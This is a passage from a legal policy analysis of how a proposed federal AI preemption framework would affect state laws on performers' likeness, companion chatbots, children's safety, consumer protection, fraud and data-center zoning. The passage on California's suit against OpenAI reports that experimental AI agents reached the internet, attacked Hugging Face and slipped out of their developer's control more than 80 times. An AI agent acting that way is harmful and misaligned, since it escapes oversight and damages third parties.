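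Colorado's 2024 act is the best evidence for the narrow reading, under which the exception does not cover AI-specific consumer laws. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, listed the act as "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence" in a 2025 release, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids*. If the exception covered such laws, it would protect the one state statute that Trump singled out for criticism in December. The White House can hardly have intended that, and most other AI laws could also pass as consumer protection with a little redrafting.

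A court that applied the presumption against preemption might resolve the doubt in the states' favor and adopt the broad reading. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "whether or not those laws refer to AI", or by expressly excluding laws that refer to AI.

### Amended laws and uneven burdens

Even on the narrow reading, a court would have to decide when a law singles out AI. A legislature might, for example, add the words "including by means of AI" to the state's fraud statute. The addition would create no new duty, because the statute already covered fraud committed with AI. To protect such updates, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recommended clarifying in the 2025 moratorium proposals that a state does not regulate AI merely by updating an existing law to cover violations committed with it.

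The result would probably differ if the legislature doubled the sentence for fraud committed with AI, because two people who told the same lie would then face different penalties. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, want courts to separate an amendment from the original law. In their example, a state amends its general privacy law so that only companies using AI models must assess the impact of their data processing. Federal law could preempt that amendment and leave the rest of the privacy law in force. This approach is sensible, but the White House framework does not include it.

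Other laws never mention AI but affect it more than they affect anything else. Cantwell's example was robocall laws. Arkansas has restricted automatic dialing for telemarketing since 1981 and Louisiana since 1991. These laws treat dialing by a machine differently from dialing by a person, and Cantwell argued that the moratorium's exemption for general laws would therefore not have protected them.

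That exemption was stricter than the one the White House later proposed, because it required general laws to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, warned that facial recognition and data protection laws might fail this requirement. The White House put no such condition in its exemption, so an old robocall or privacy statute would have a better chance of surviving under the framework. The Free Exercise cases would also support such a statute, since they allow a neutral law to have uneven effects.

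Frazier and Thierer describe a more precise test, taken from the moratorium bill, which is whether a law treats AI the same way as non-AI systems that do comparable work. Robocall laws pass easily because they cover dialing machines with and without AI. Facial recognition laws are harder to judge because almost every modern system uses AI. A court would have little to compare these systems with except a guard looking at faces, and no state regulates guards in the same way.

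### How abstractly to describe a law

A court could often treat the same law as either generally applicable or specific to AI, depending on how it described the law. Just Security gives the example of laws that require bias audits of automated hiring tools. A court could call these laws general because the principle behind them is that employers may not discriminate, or specific to AI because that is what their text covers. Lawyers call this a level-of-generality problem, and the White House gave no instruction on which level to use.

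Judging whether a law is generally applicable only by its underlying principle, or only by its text, would produce odd results. Nearly every AI law applies some older duty not to injure, deceive or discriminate, so under the first test the exception for generally applicable laws would cover almost all of them. Under the second, a law could be preempted simply because it names AI, even if its requirements for AI are no stricter than those for anything else.

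Whether a law counts as general also depends on how AI is defined. The 2025 moratorium covered "automated decision systems", which included statistical models that produce a score or recommendation to influence a human decision. Frazier and Thierer advised states worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen their anti-discrimination laws for all automated decision systems. But such a law would itself have been about a technology the moratorium covered. A cautious state would have had to regulate all lending decisions, including those a loan officer made without software. The White House did not define AI in the framework, so a state could not tell how broad a law had to be to count as general.

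### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Bullock gives Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example of a law that does not mention AI but was plainly prompted by it. The act, formally the Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), amended a 1984 statute on personal rights. It gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, and defines "voice" to include a simulation. Anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public without authorization can be sued.

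A separate provision applies to anyone who distributes "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize it. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the act.

Kilpatrick Townsend judged that an act following the framework would preempt the digital-replica laws of Arkansas, California, Illinois, New York and Tennessee. It thought this would happen whether or not Congress replaced them, since the White House asked Congress only to "consider" a federal law on digital replicas. If Congress preempted these laws without replacing them, performers would lose their protection against AI imitations. Tennessee would lose a statute much like the one the White House has in mind, including its exceptions for news,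 satire and parody.

However, Kilpatrick Townsend did not examine the wording of Tennessee's act, most of which supports the opposite conclusion. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* notes that the act also covers humans who imitate other artists, and Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* says it may extend to cover bands. A law that a human singer can break does not obviously single out AI. The framework's ban on burdening AI use would not clearly apply either, because it protects only activity that would be lawful without AI.

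A company challenging the act would point to the legislature's motive. The closest precedent is *Kindred Nursing Centers, L. P. v. Clark* (2017), which applied the Federal Arbitration Act. That federal act lets courts refuse to enforce arbitration agreements on "generally applicable" grounds such as fraud, but not under rules that single out arbitration. Kentucky's highest court had held that a representative could not give up someone's right to a jury trial without explicit authority. The rule was framed around constitutional rights, but the Supreme Court found that it singled out arbitration agreements. The Court explained that the federal act also displaces rules against contracts that "(oh so coincidentally) have the defining features of arbitration agreements."

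That argument is fairly weak against the ELVIS Act's property right, which covers photographs and human imitators and builds on a 1984 statute. It is much stronger against the provision on tools. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) described that provision as taking "direct aim at AI platforms", and few other products seem to have the main function of producing one particular person's voice. The provision could also fall under the framework's prohibition on penalizing developers for what others do. The provision would rarely affect a general-purpose chatbot, because imitating a particular person is not the chatbot's primary purpose, but a service built to clone one singer's voice would be exposed to liability. Most likely, the property right would survive and the provision on tools would be in serious doubt.

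Kilpatrick Townsend may be right about some of the other four states. It says California and Illinois ban using AI to create a digital replica of a person to do work the person would otherwise have done. A ban worded that way is specific to AI. But the White House asked Congress to preempt only AI laws that impose undue burdens, and Kilpatrick Townsend's prediction leaves out that condition.

Congress tried to solve this problem for Tennessee in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee feared that the moratorium would remove protection for artists. Senator Ted Cruz replied that the text did not affect the ELVIS Act "in any way", as Privacy Daily reported in *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Wont Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). The two then agreed on an amendment that listed laws protecting a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness" as examples of generally applicable laws.

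The R Street Institute welcomed the amendment in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, saying it only spelled out what was already true. Arnold and Bullock thought the amendment would probably fail to protect the ELVIS Act, because they read the condition about disproportionate burdens as applying to every listed law and expected AI companies to bear almost all of the Act's burden. Blackburn eventually opposed her own amendment, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), and the Senate struck out the moratorium.

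The framework's exception omits both the list meant to help Tennessee and the condition that worried Arnold and Bullock. The White House mentioned children, fraud and consumers, but the ELVIS Act mainly protects performers. Tennessee would therefore have to rely on the words "general applicability" alone to defend the act.

### Whether existing law is enough

An exception limited to general laws makes sense if those laws can deal with most of the harm that AI causes. Cato argues that they can, because a law aimed at a harm does not need rewriting each time someone finds a new way to cause it. It points to courts that have used ordinary rules of professional conduct to punish lawyers for filing documents with citations invented by AI. It also cites a notice from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reminding members that existing rules apply when they use AI. The head of the Consumer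 Financial Protection Bureau said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

Frazier and Thierer add civil rights laws, product recalls, product liability and the common law. They compare AI with the early internet, when Congress limited state taxes and telecommunications rules without always putting new federal rules in their place.

These examples show that old rules can apply to new technology. The FINRA and Bureau examples are weaker evidence about state law, since FINRA operates under federal oversight and the Bureau is a federal agency. The Massachusetts advisory is more relevant, but an attorney general's opinion that a law covers AI does not bind a court.

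Cato also concedes that general laws can fit AI badly. State privacy and online safety laws could burden AI heavily and still count as general, so exempting them from preemption would not guarantee light regulation. Other rules may be too strict because their drafters did not anticipate AI. The federal Department of Transportation, for instance, has considered whether it needs to change its rules to allow autonomous vehicles. To address these problems, Cato suggests regulatory sandboxes, which the White House also recommended.

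Just Security makes the opposite complaint, that general law may not cover AI at all. It accuses AI companies of opposing new AI laws by saying existing law is adequate, then arguing, when sued under existing law, that it does not cover what they do. It reports that in suits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability law, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy.

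A company can consistently believe both that the law is adequate and that it has not broken it, and judges may reject the defenses. But if judges accepted them, Cato's argument would be much weaker, and under the framework a state could not easily close the gap with a statute about chatbots. Just Security cites nearly 100 measures in 38 states as evidence that legislators already consider existing law insufficient. Those measures are good evidence of what legislators believe, though many state AI laws have little to do with gaps in liability.

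States could still respond with broader laws. R Street predicted in 2025 that they would use an exception for general laws to regulate AI "without calling it such." For example, a legislature that wanted product liability to cover chatbots could declare that all software is a product. The law would not single out AI, but it would also expose the makers of spreadsheets and video games to lawsuits the legislature never intended.

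## Child-protection laws

Many of the newest state AI laws are meant to protect children. President Trump's December order, Part I of the framework, and Part VII of the framework each describe differently which of these laws should survive preemption. Some child-protection laws would survive under all three descriptions. For laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, the result would depend on which wording Congress adopted.

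### Three versions of the exemption

The December order, as printed in the Federal Register, exempted state AI laws "relating to" child safety protections, which easily includes chatbot statutes. Part I of the framework protects only "generally applicable" laws, which probably excludes chatbot statutes.

Part VII adds the ambiguous phrase "particular laws to protect children", which could be read broadly to include AI-specific laws. Part I gives some support to this reading because it already protects general laws about children, and Part VII would be redundant if it covered only those. But policy papers often contain repetition. The phrase also covers fraud and consumer laws, and a court could hardly read it broadly for children and narrowly for consumers.

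The exemption therefore narrowed between December and March, unless "particular laws" includes AI-specific ones. Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) calls the framework's language on children a "significant carve-out" from preemption, but describes the laws states would keep as their general child-protection laws. A carve-out limited to general laws would do little to protect a new chatbot law, though it would be significant for an old criminal statute.

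States could not sue over the difference between the order and the framework, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. They could cite the order as evidence of what the White House meant, because Trump's advisers may have thought their wording followed his instruction, although they may instead have departed from it.

### Abuse images and general online laws

Criminal bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material are the state AI laws safest from preemption. In April 2026, Kilpatrick Townsend found that 45 states, all but Alaska, Colorado, Massachusetts, Ohio and Vermont, had updated their criminal laws to cover AI-generated images and deepfakes of minors. All three wordings protect these bans. The prohibition on burdening AI use does not apply to them because it covers only activity that would be lawful without AI.

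If these bans still count as generally applicable after being updated, as Kilpatrick Townsend assumes, a state can add AI to an older statute without losing the exception. A state that punished the maker of an image generator for its users' crimes would have a weaker case against preemption, because the framework would bar states from penalizing developers for what others do.

Kilpatrick Townsend also expects age-appropriate design codes to survive, though it concedes that the framework does not say so explicitly. These codes regulate how all online services, with or without AI, design products that children may use. California, Maryland, Nebraska, South Carolina and Vermont have passed them. The firm takes the same view of general privacy laws as they apply to children. It gives the example of Kentucky, which relies partly on its data protection act in its suit against Character.AI, a companion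 chatbot company.

The prediction seems sound because Kentucky is enforcing a general law against an AI company. The same exception should protect the suit that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the states accuse the company of breaking their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults.

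California's new limits on social media for children under 16 would probably survive too. Lecher (2026) explains in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that platforms must either remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for these users or bar the users entirely. Because infinite scroll does not need AI, the exception for general laws could let a state keep these limits but lose a chatbot notice requirement that may burden companies less.

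### What the first chatbot laws require

California's *Companion chatbots* law (SB 243, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

The law covers a system based on what it can do, regardless of how the company markets it. *The Rest of the West*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, warns that the law may therefore reach tutoring programs and general-purpose chatbots.

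An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. SB 243 requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was;
- maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol;
- tell any user they know to be a minor that the chatbot is AI, and repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, with a reminder to take a break;
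- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors; and
- from 1 July 2027, report each year to the state's suicide prevention office on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made.

An operator without a suicide protocol may not let its chatbot talk to users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees and damages equal to their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

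New York's first chatbot law took effect two months earlier and is shorter. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires an operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires the operator to notify users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and then at least every three hours. Both duties apply to users of all ages. The attorney general enforces the law, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention, according to the radio station WSHU (2025).

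Washington and Oregon built on California's law in 2026 with statutes that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington requires a notice at the start of a conversation, repeated every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The chatbot may not claim to be human, and its crisis protocol must also cover eating disorders.

Washington also restricts how a chatbot keeps a minor's attention. Operators must prevent their chatbots from praising minors excessively, imitating a romantic relationship, discouraging breaks, or encouraging minors to withhold information from trusted adults. Injured users can sue for their actual losses under the state's Consumer Protection Act. A court can award up to three times those losses, subject to a $25,000 cap, according to Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law*. The ERISA cases suggest that placing the rules under that act would not by itself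 make them generally applicable.

Oregon's law covers fewer systems than California's, because it applies only to chatbots that behave like companions, for example by remembering a user and starting emotional conversations. But its duties to minors apply when an operator "has reason to believe" a user is a minor, whereas California requires actual knowledge. Oregon also bars chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors and from using rewards to keep them talking. If a user remains in distress after a referral, the operator must provide "additional intervention", which the law does not define. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, as in California.

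Other states passed similar laws in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island, and reports that all the enacted laws require both disclosure and a crisis protocol. Hawaii followed, bringing the total to 12 states by July (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

### The stricter laws of autumn 2026

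California and New York then went well beyond requiring notices and crisis referrals. On 10 September, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. Operators must either determine every user's age or protect every user as a minor (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Lecher reports that the law also limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Levy adds that developers must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

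Adam's Law also appears to replace part of SB 243. The August text of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* drops SB 243's separate duties to known minors and adds a new chapter on children's safety. California's three-hour reminder for minors, which Kilpatrick Townsend discussed in April, may therefore disappear even without federal preemption.

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It leaves the first law in force and bans 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. These include obvious dangers, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. They also include ordinary chatbot behavior, such as flattering a minor, offering personal opinions, implying a personal or professional relationship, or using personal information that the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier.

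The law covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, with narrow exceptions for uses such as customer service. An operator must check users' ages before offering the banned features and cannot just accept a user's claim to be an adult. It must offer at least two ways to prove age, one of which either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

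Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. For example, if a 15-year-old told a tutoring chatbot on Monday that exams made her anxious, it could not use this on Wednesday to suggest a calmer study plan. If it told her that it preferred her second draft, that might count as a personal opinion. The legislature plainly wanted to stop chatbots from posing as friends, but the wording may also make them less useful for tutoring.

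### Whether the chatbot laws would fall

The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend concluded in April that legislation following the framework would preempt California's and New York's requirements for chatbots that minors use, including the requirement for periodic reminders, because it would leave only generally applicable laws in force. On that reading, it would also preempt the stricter laws of autumn 2026.

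The firm said the rules in both states apply to known minors, but New York's 2025 law protects every user. New York would therefore have trouble defending that law as a child-protection measure and would need to rely on the consumer-protection exception. California would have the same trouble with its crisis protocol, which also covers adults.

On the opposite reading, "particular laws to protect children" keeps the December order's exemption and protects AI-specific laws. The administration's dealings with state legislatures in spring 2026 support this reading. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that the White House pressed states to drop safety rules for frontier models but allowed child-safety bills on companion chatbots to proceed.

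Tennessee is the clearest example. On 24 March, four days after the White House published the framework, State Senator Ken Yager promoted a bill to regulate both frontier models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment removing the frontier-model rules. Bills on frontier models in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or lost provisions under federal pressure. MultiState found that states increasingly regarded chatbot rules as the safer choice because the December order exempted child safety.

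This is good evidence that the White House did not consider every chatbot law for children an undue burden. It is weaker evidence of what a federal statute would preempt. The White House may have left these bills alone because opposing them would have been unpopular, or because it expected Congress to replace them later. A court would also give the statute's text far more weight than the administration's lobbying in Tennessee.

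On the framework's text alone, Kilpatrick Townsend has the better argument about the exception. But a chatbot law outside the exception might still pass the burden test. A reminder every three hours would probably survive a balancing test, as Maine's chatbot notice would. New York's ban on 12 features would be much harder to defend because it restricts what a chatbot can say and remember and leaves operators unsure of its limits. A company might also argue that a ban on design features regulates AI development, which the framework would bar states from doing however light the burden.

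Differences between the laws make each one more expensive to comply with. The Future of Privacy Forum expects some companies to show all users Washington's hourly notice because varying the schedule by age is awkward. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law suggests that at least one large developer can tolerate strict rules, but smaller companies may struggle to pay for an audit.

There is little evidence yet about how well the newer laws work or what burdens they impose, because many have not taken effect. The Washington and Oregon laws and New York's second law start in January 2027. The law school at Washington University in St. Louis lists a July start that year for Idaho's and Nebraska's laws. A June version of California's Adam's Law sets the same month for its risk assessments. If a court weighed the laws' burdens and benefits soon after Congress acted, it would have to rely largely on predictions.

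Congress could also preempt only part of a chatbot law. If Congress copied the December order's exemption for child safety, Washington State could probably keep its hourly notice for minors but might lose the notice it requires every three hours for adults. The California and Washington laws and New York's second law have severability clauses, which keep the rest of a statute in force when a court strikes down one part. Oregon's law has no such clause, so losing one part could put more of the statute at risk.

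### The proposed federal duties

The White House would replace some of these protections with federal ones. In Part I, it asks Congress to require AI services "likely to be accessed by minors" to check or estimate users' ages (age assurance). The method, such as a parent's confirmation, should be commercially reasonable and protect privacy. These services would also need features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

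Parents would get tools to manage their children's privacy settings, screen time, account controls and content exposure. Congress would also affirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI, including limits on collecting children's data for model training and targeted advertising. Cooley compares the proposals to the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require default safety settings for minors and tools for their parents.

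Children in states without chatbot laws, which still included most states in July 2026, would gain the most. The federal duties would also cover more services than some state laws do, because they would apply to any AI service that minors are likely to use, not only companion chatbots. Age assurance would close a gap in SB 243, which gives a company special duties only to users it knows are minors. A company can avoid knowing by never asking users their age.

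If the federal duties replaced the state laws, children in the stricter states would lose protections. The White House does not propose requiring reminders that a chatbot is not human, limits on flattery or emotional manipulation, or independent audits. Adults would lose more, since the proposed duties cover only minors. A 30-year-old New Yorker who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts would no longer have a legal right to a crisis referral, although a company might still provide one.

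Enforcement would probably weaken too. The White House does not say who should enforce the federal duties or what the penalties should be, and it tells Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and "ambiguous standards about permissible content". The warning about ambiguity is reasonable, given the vague terms in New York's law. If Congress left enforcement to a federal agency and preempted private suits, a family in California could no longer claim $1,000 per violation under SB 243. The family might still sue under negligence or product liability law, as others already have over deaths linked to chatbots.

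These federal duties were still proposals when most of the state laws passed. In June, the White House offered to trade preemption for child-safety legislation, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The House passed a package of online child-safety bills on 29 June, but its future was unclear because the Senate had different versions of some measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

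Congress could make the federal duties a minimum that states could exceed. Children in states with no chatbot law would gain age checks and parental controls, and New York could keep its ban on chatbots that pose as friends. Congress could still set one national reminder schedule.

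## Consumer, fraud, zoning and government-use laws

The doubt about "particular laws" matters less for consumer protection and fraud than for child protection, because every state has a general consumer protection statute broad enough to cover many AI companies.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. Massachusetts's Chapter 93A, for example, covers "unfair and deceptive acts and practices" in any trade or commerce, according to the state Attorney General's Office. A practice is usually deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. It can be unfair without being deceptive, for instance if it causes serious harm that customers cannot avoid. An attorney general can demand documents, sue for penalties, and ask a court to order changes. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Compliance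 in the Wild West* (2026) describes these statutes as the tools attorneys general know best, and reports that attorneys general are using them on AI companies without waiting for new laws.

Texas brought an early case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious false statements, of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and therefore deceptive. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces paid nothing but agreed to explain in its advertising how it calculates such figures and to warn customers in writing of known harmful uses. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* calls it the first state settlement over deceptive marketing of AI software. Pieces disputed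 the state's account, and Alder, the editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, quotes its objections that the settlement never mentioned the safety of its products and that the industry has no common system for classifying such errors.

Massachusetts looked more closely at how Earnest Operations, a student lender, built the AI models it used to decide who got loans and on what terms. One input was the average default rate at a borrower's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that this input made the model more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. It also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and had not tested them for unequal effects. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the default rate, adopt written policies on AI, and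 report regularly to the state.

Attorneys general had less control over what happened to Character.AI. Several states began investigating the companion chatbot company after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, and found potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The company then entered bankruptcy. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale, partly because a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors (Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). In November, 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to sell the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)).

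On 2 December the company named the winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform and its models, and Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Consumer law applies to any new owner, but only a court order, a binding agreement or a more specific statute could make that owner keep the limits on minors.

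Other cases are still pending. Pennsylvania accused Character.AI of practicing medicine without a license because some of its chatbots claimed to be licensed psychiatrists. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described Kentucky's complaint against the same company as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer statutes. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa, one of the eight states, alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children. Such suits can change a product as much as a new statute would. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

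### How much of this enforcement would survive

Cooley concluded that the framework leaves this kind of enforcement "untouched". That seems right for a case like the one against Pieces. Exaggerating a product's accuracy is deceptive whether or not the product uses AI, and Texas acted over Pieces's own statements.

The case against Earnest would be harder to defend. Chapter 93A is a general law, but Massachusetts objected to how the lender trained and tested its models, and the settlement removed an input from one of them. Another lender could argue that the state was regulating AI development, which the framework would forbid. Nelson Mullins' *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) predicts that the line between AI development and general consumer protection would become "the central fight" if Congress enacted the framework.

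California has since filed a case that falls on that line. In mid-November 2026, it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which both long predate AI.

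A federal act that copied the framework would probably affect parts of this suit differently. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards resembles the claim against Pieces. The nuisance claim concerns how OpenAI tests unreleased models. A court order to monitor those tests would regulate AI development in the ordinary sense, even though nuisance law is general. OpenAI could not rely on the ban on penalizing developers for third parties' conduct, because it ran the agents itself. The nuisance claim would survive only if Congress let the exception for general laws override the ban on regulating development.

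Settling a case could also help a state, because duties a company agrees to may be harder to preempt than duties imposed by a general rule. Earnest's duties come from an agreement it signed, so they have some of the protection that the Supreme Court gave the airline's own promises in *Wolens*. If Massachusetts wrote the same terms into a code for every lender that uses AI, that code would be more like the fare advertising guidelines in *Morales*.

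### Chatbot notices and AI labels

Kilpatrick Townsend, however, expects the framework to preempt laws that make businesses tell customers they are talking to a chatbot. The firm reads the exception narrowly and concludes that these laws don't qualify because they are not generally applicable. It lists California, Colorado, Maine, New York and Utah as states with some version of this requirement.

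Some of the five states' laws are more exposed to preemption than others. California's bot law, in effect since 2019, forbids secretly using an automated account to deceive someone into a purchase or to influence a vote. It defines a bot by automation and never mentions AI, so California could argue that it is a general law. California's newer law on companion chatbots singles out AI, as do the laws of Maine, New York and Utah. Colorado's original notice requirement was part of its 2024 act and disappeared with it, but the state's 2026 law on companion chatbots also requires a notice.

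A state would defend its notice as a particular law to protect consumers. Maine has the strongest argument because its requirement applies only where a consumer could be misled, which is close to the ordinary test for deception. Maine could say its requirement only spells out how an old rule applies to a new technology. New York's repeated notices would be harder to defend this way. A user who has already read that a chatbot is not human is unlikely to be deceived three hours later, so the repetition seems meant to limit emotional dependence. New York would have to defend it as protection from that harm rather than from deception.

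Nelson Mullins's summary gives states some support because it describes the exception by subject, saying that states keep authority over fraud and consumer protection. But the firm also asked whether Colorado's 2024 act regulated AI development or protected consumers, and found no answer in the framework.

If Maine lost its statute, it could still sue a business whose chatbot posed as a person, but it would have to prove that the pretense was likely to affect customers' decisions. With the statute, Maine can require the notice without proving this in each case, and businesses know in advance what to do. Utah's AI law says that a business cannot escape a consumer protection claim by blaming generative AI for a false statement. Utah would probably keep this useful provision because it only confirms that the general law applies.

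Since 10 November 2025, New York has also required a business to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" when it uses a customer's personal data to set an individual price (Kelley Drye (2025)). The requirement covers simple formulas as well as AI, but not a salesperson who guesses what a customer can afford. New York could compare it to a robocall law, which covers all kinds of automation.

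California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, goes further by regulating what AI systems produce. Companies that make generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must place a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they generate, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system. California postponed these duties from January to August 2026. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

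California could defend the act as a way to prevent fraud, since a hidden mark can help expose a fake recording. But the act is more vulnerable than a chatbot notice requirement because an AI company has to build the marking into its system, while a shop can add a notice to its chat window without changing the model behind it. A court could call the marking requirement regulation of AI development. The act also requires companies to revoke the license of anyone they know has removed the marking feature. A company penalized for not doing so could argue that California was punishing it for someone else's conduct, though California would answer that the company had broken its own duty.

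### Fraud and impersonation

States would keep most of their power over AI scams. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for bail money is committing theft by deception, which a prosecutor can charge without an AI statute.

Some states have passed more specific laws anyway. In 2025 Pennsylvania created the crime of digital forgery, which covers passing off a computer-generated likeness of a real person as genuine to defraud or injure someone. This law might not count as generally applicable on the narrow reading of the exception, but it does not seem to violate any of the framework's prohibitions. Fraud is unlawful even without AI, and Pennsylvania punishes the forger, not the company that made the software. The White House also wants Congress to "augment existing law enforcement efforts" against AI impersonation scams, which suggests that Congress would add to the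 states' work.

Coalitions of 35 attorneys general have also asked social media platforms to do more about AI-generated scams and misleading advertisements, Troutman Pepper Locke reports. The framework would bar states from penalizing "AI developers" for others' crimes, and a platform that only publishes an advertisement is not obviously a developer. A state might therefore be able to fine the platform that showed a deepfake of a famous investor but not the company whose model made it. If one company made the model and published the advertisement, the state would have to base its case on the publishing.

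### Zoning and data centers

Zoning laws divide land into districts and specify what owners may build in each. States usually leave these decisions to cities and counties, which can refuse a data center, require it to be a certain distance from homes, or limit its height and noise.

The framework's exception mentions only "state zoning laws, including state authorities", but courts would probably read it to cover cities and counties too. In *City of Columbus v. Ours Garage* (2002), a federal statute preserved the safety authority "of a State" over trucking, and the Supreme Court held that a state could delegate this authority to its cities. Cooley also reads the zoning exception as protecting both state and local efforts. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes the exception as covering zoning and siting decisions.

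In December 2025, the city council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a developer's proposal to build an AI data center. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who supported the project, had warned city officials that federal preemption was coming and that they should act while they still had a choice. Under the exception in the framework, published three months after the vote, Chandler would keep the power to reject such projects.

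The exception is also broader than the one Congress wrote for cell towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That act lets local governments decide where towers go, but they may not use zoning to prohibit wireless service, and they must give written reasons for refusing a tower. The White House suggests no such limits for data centers. It asks Congress to streamline only federal permitting.

The zoning exception would not cover a state's cap on a data center's water use, but the cap might not be preempted anyway. The White House asks Congress to preempt "state AI laws", and a water rule for all large industrial users is not an AI law. A rule written for data centers may not be one either, since many data centers also store email and stream films.

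A city or county might also try to use zoning for other purposes, such as approving a data center on the condition that nobody trains an AI model there without an outside safety audit. Even though the condition would appear in a zoning permit, a court would probably treat it as regulation of AI development because it would have nothing to do with the building's location or its effect on the neighbors.

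### A state's own use of AI

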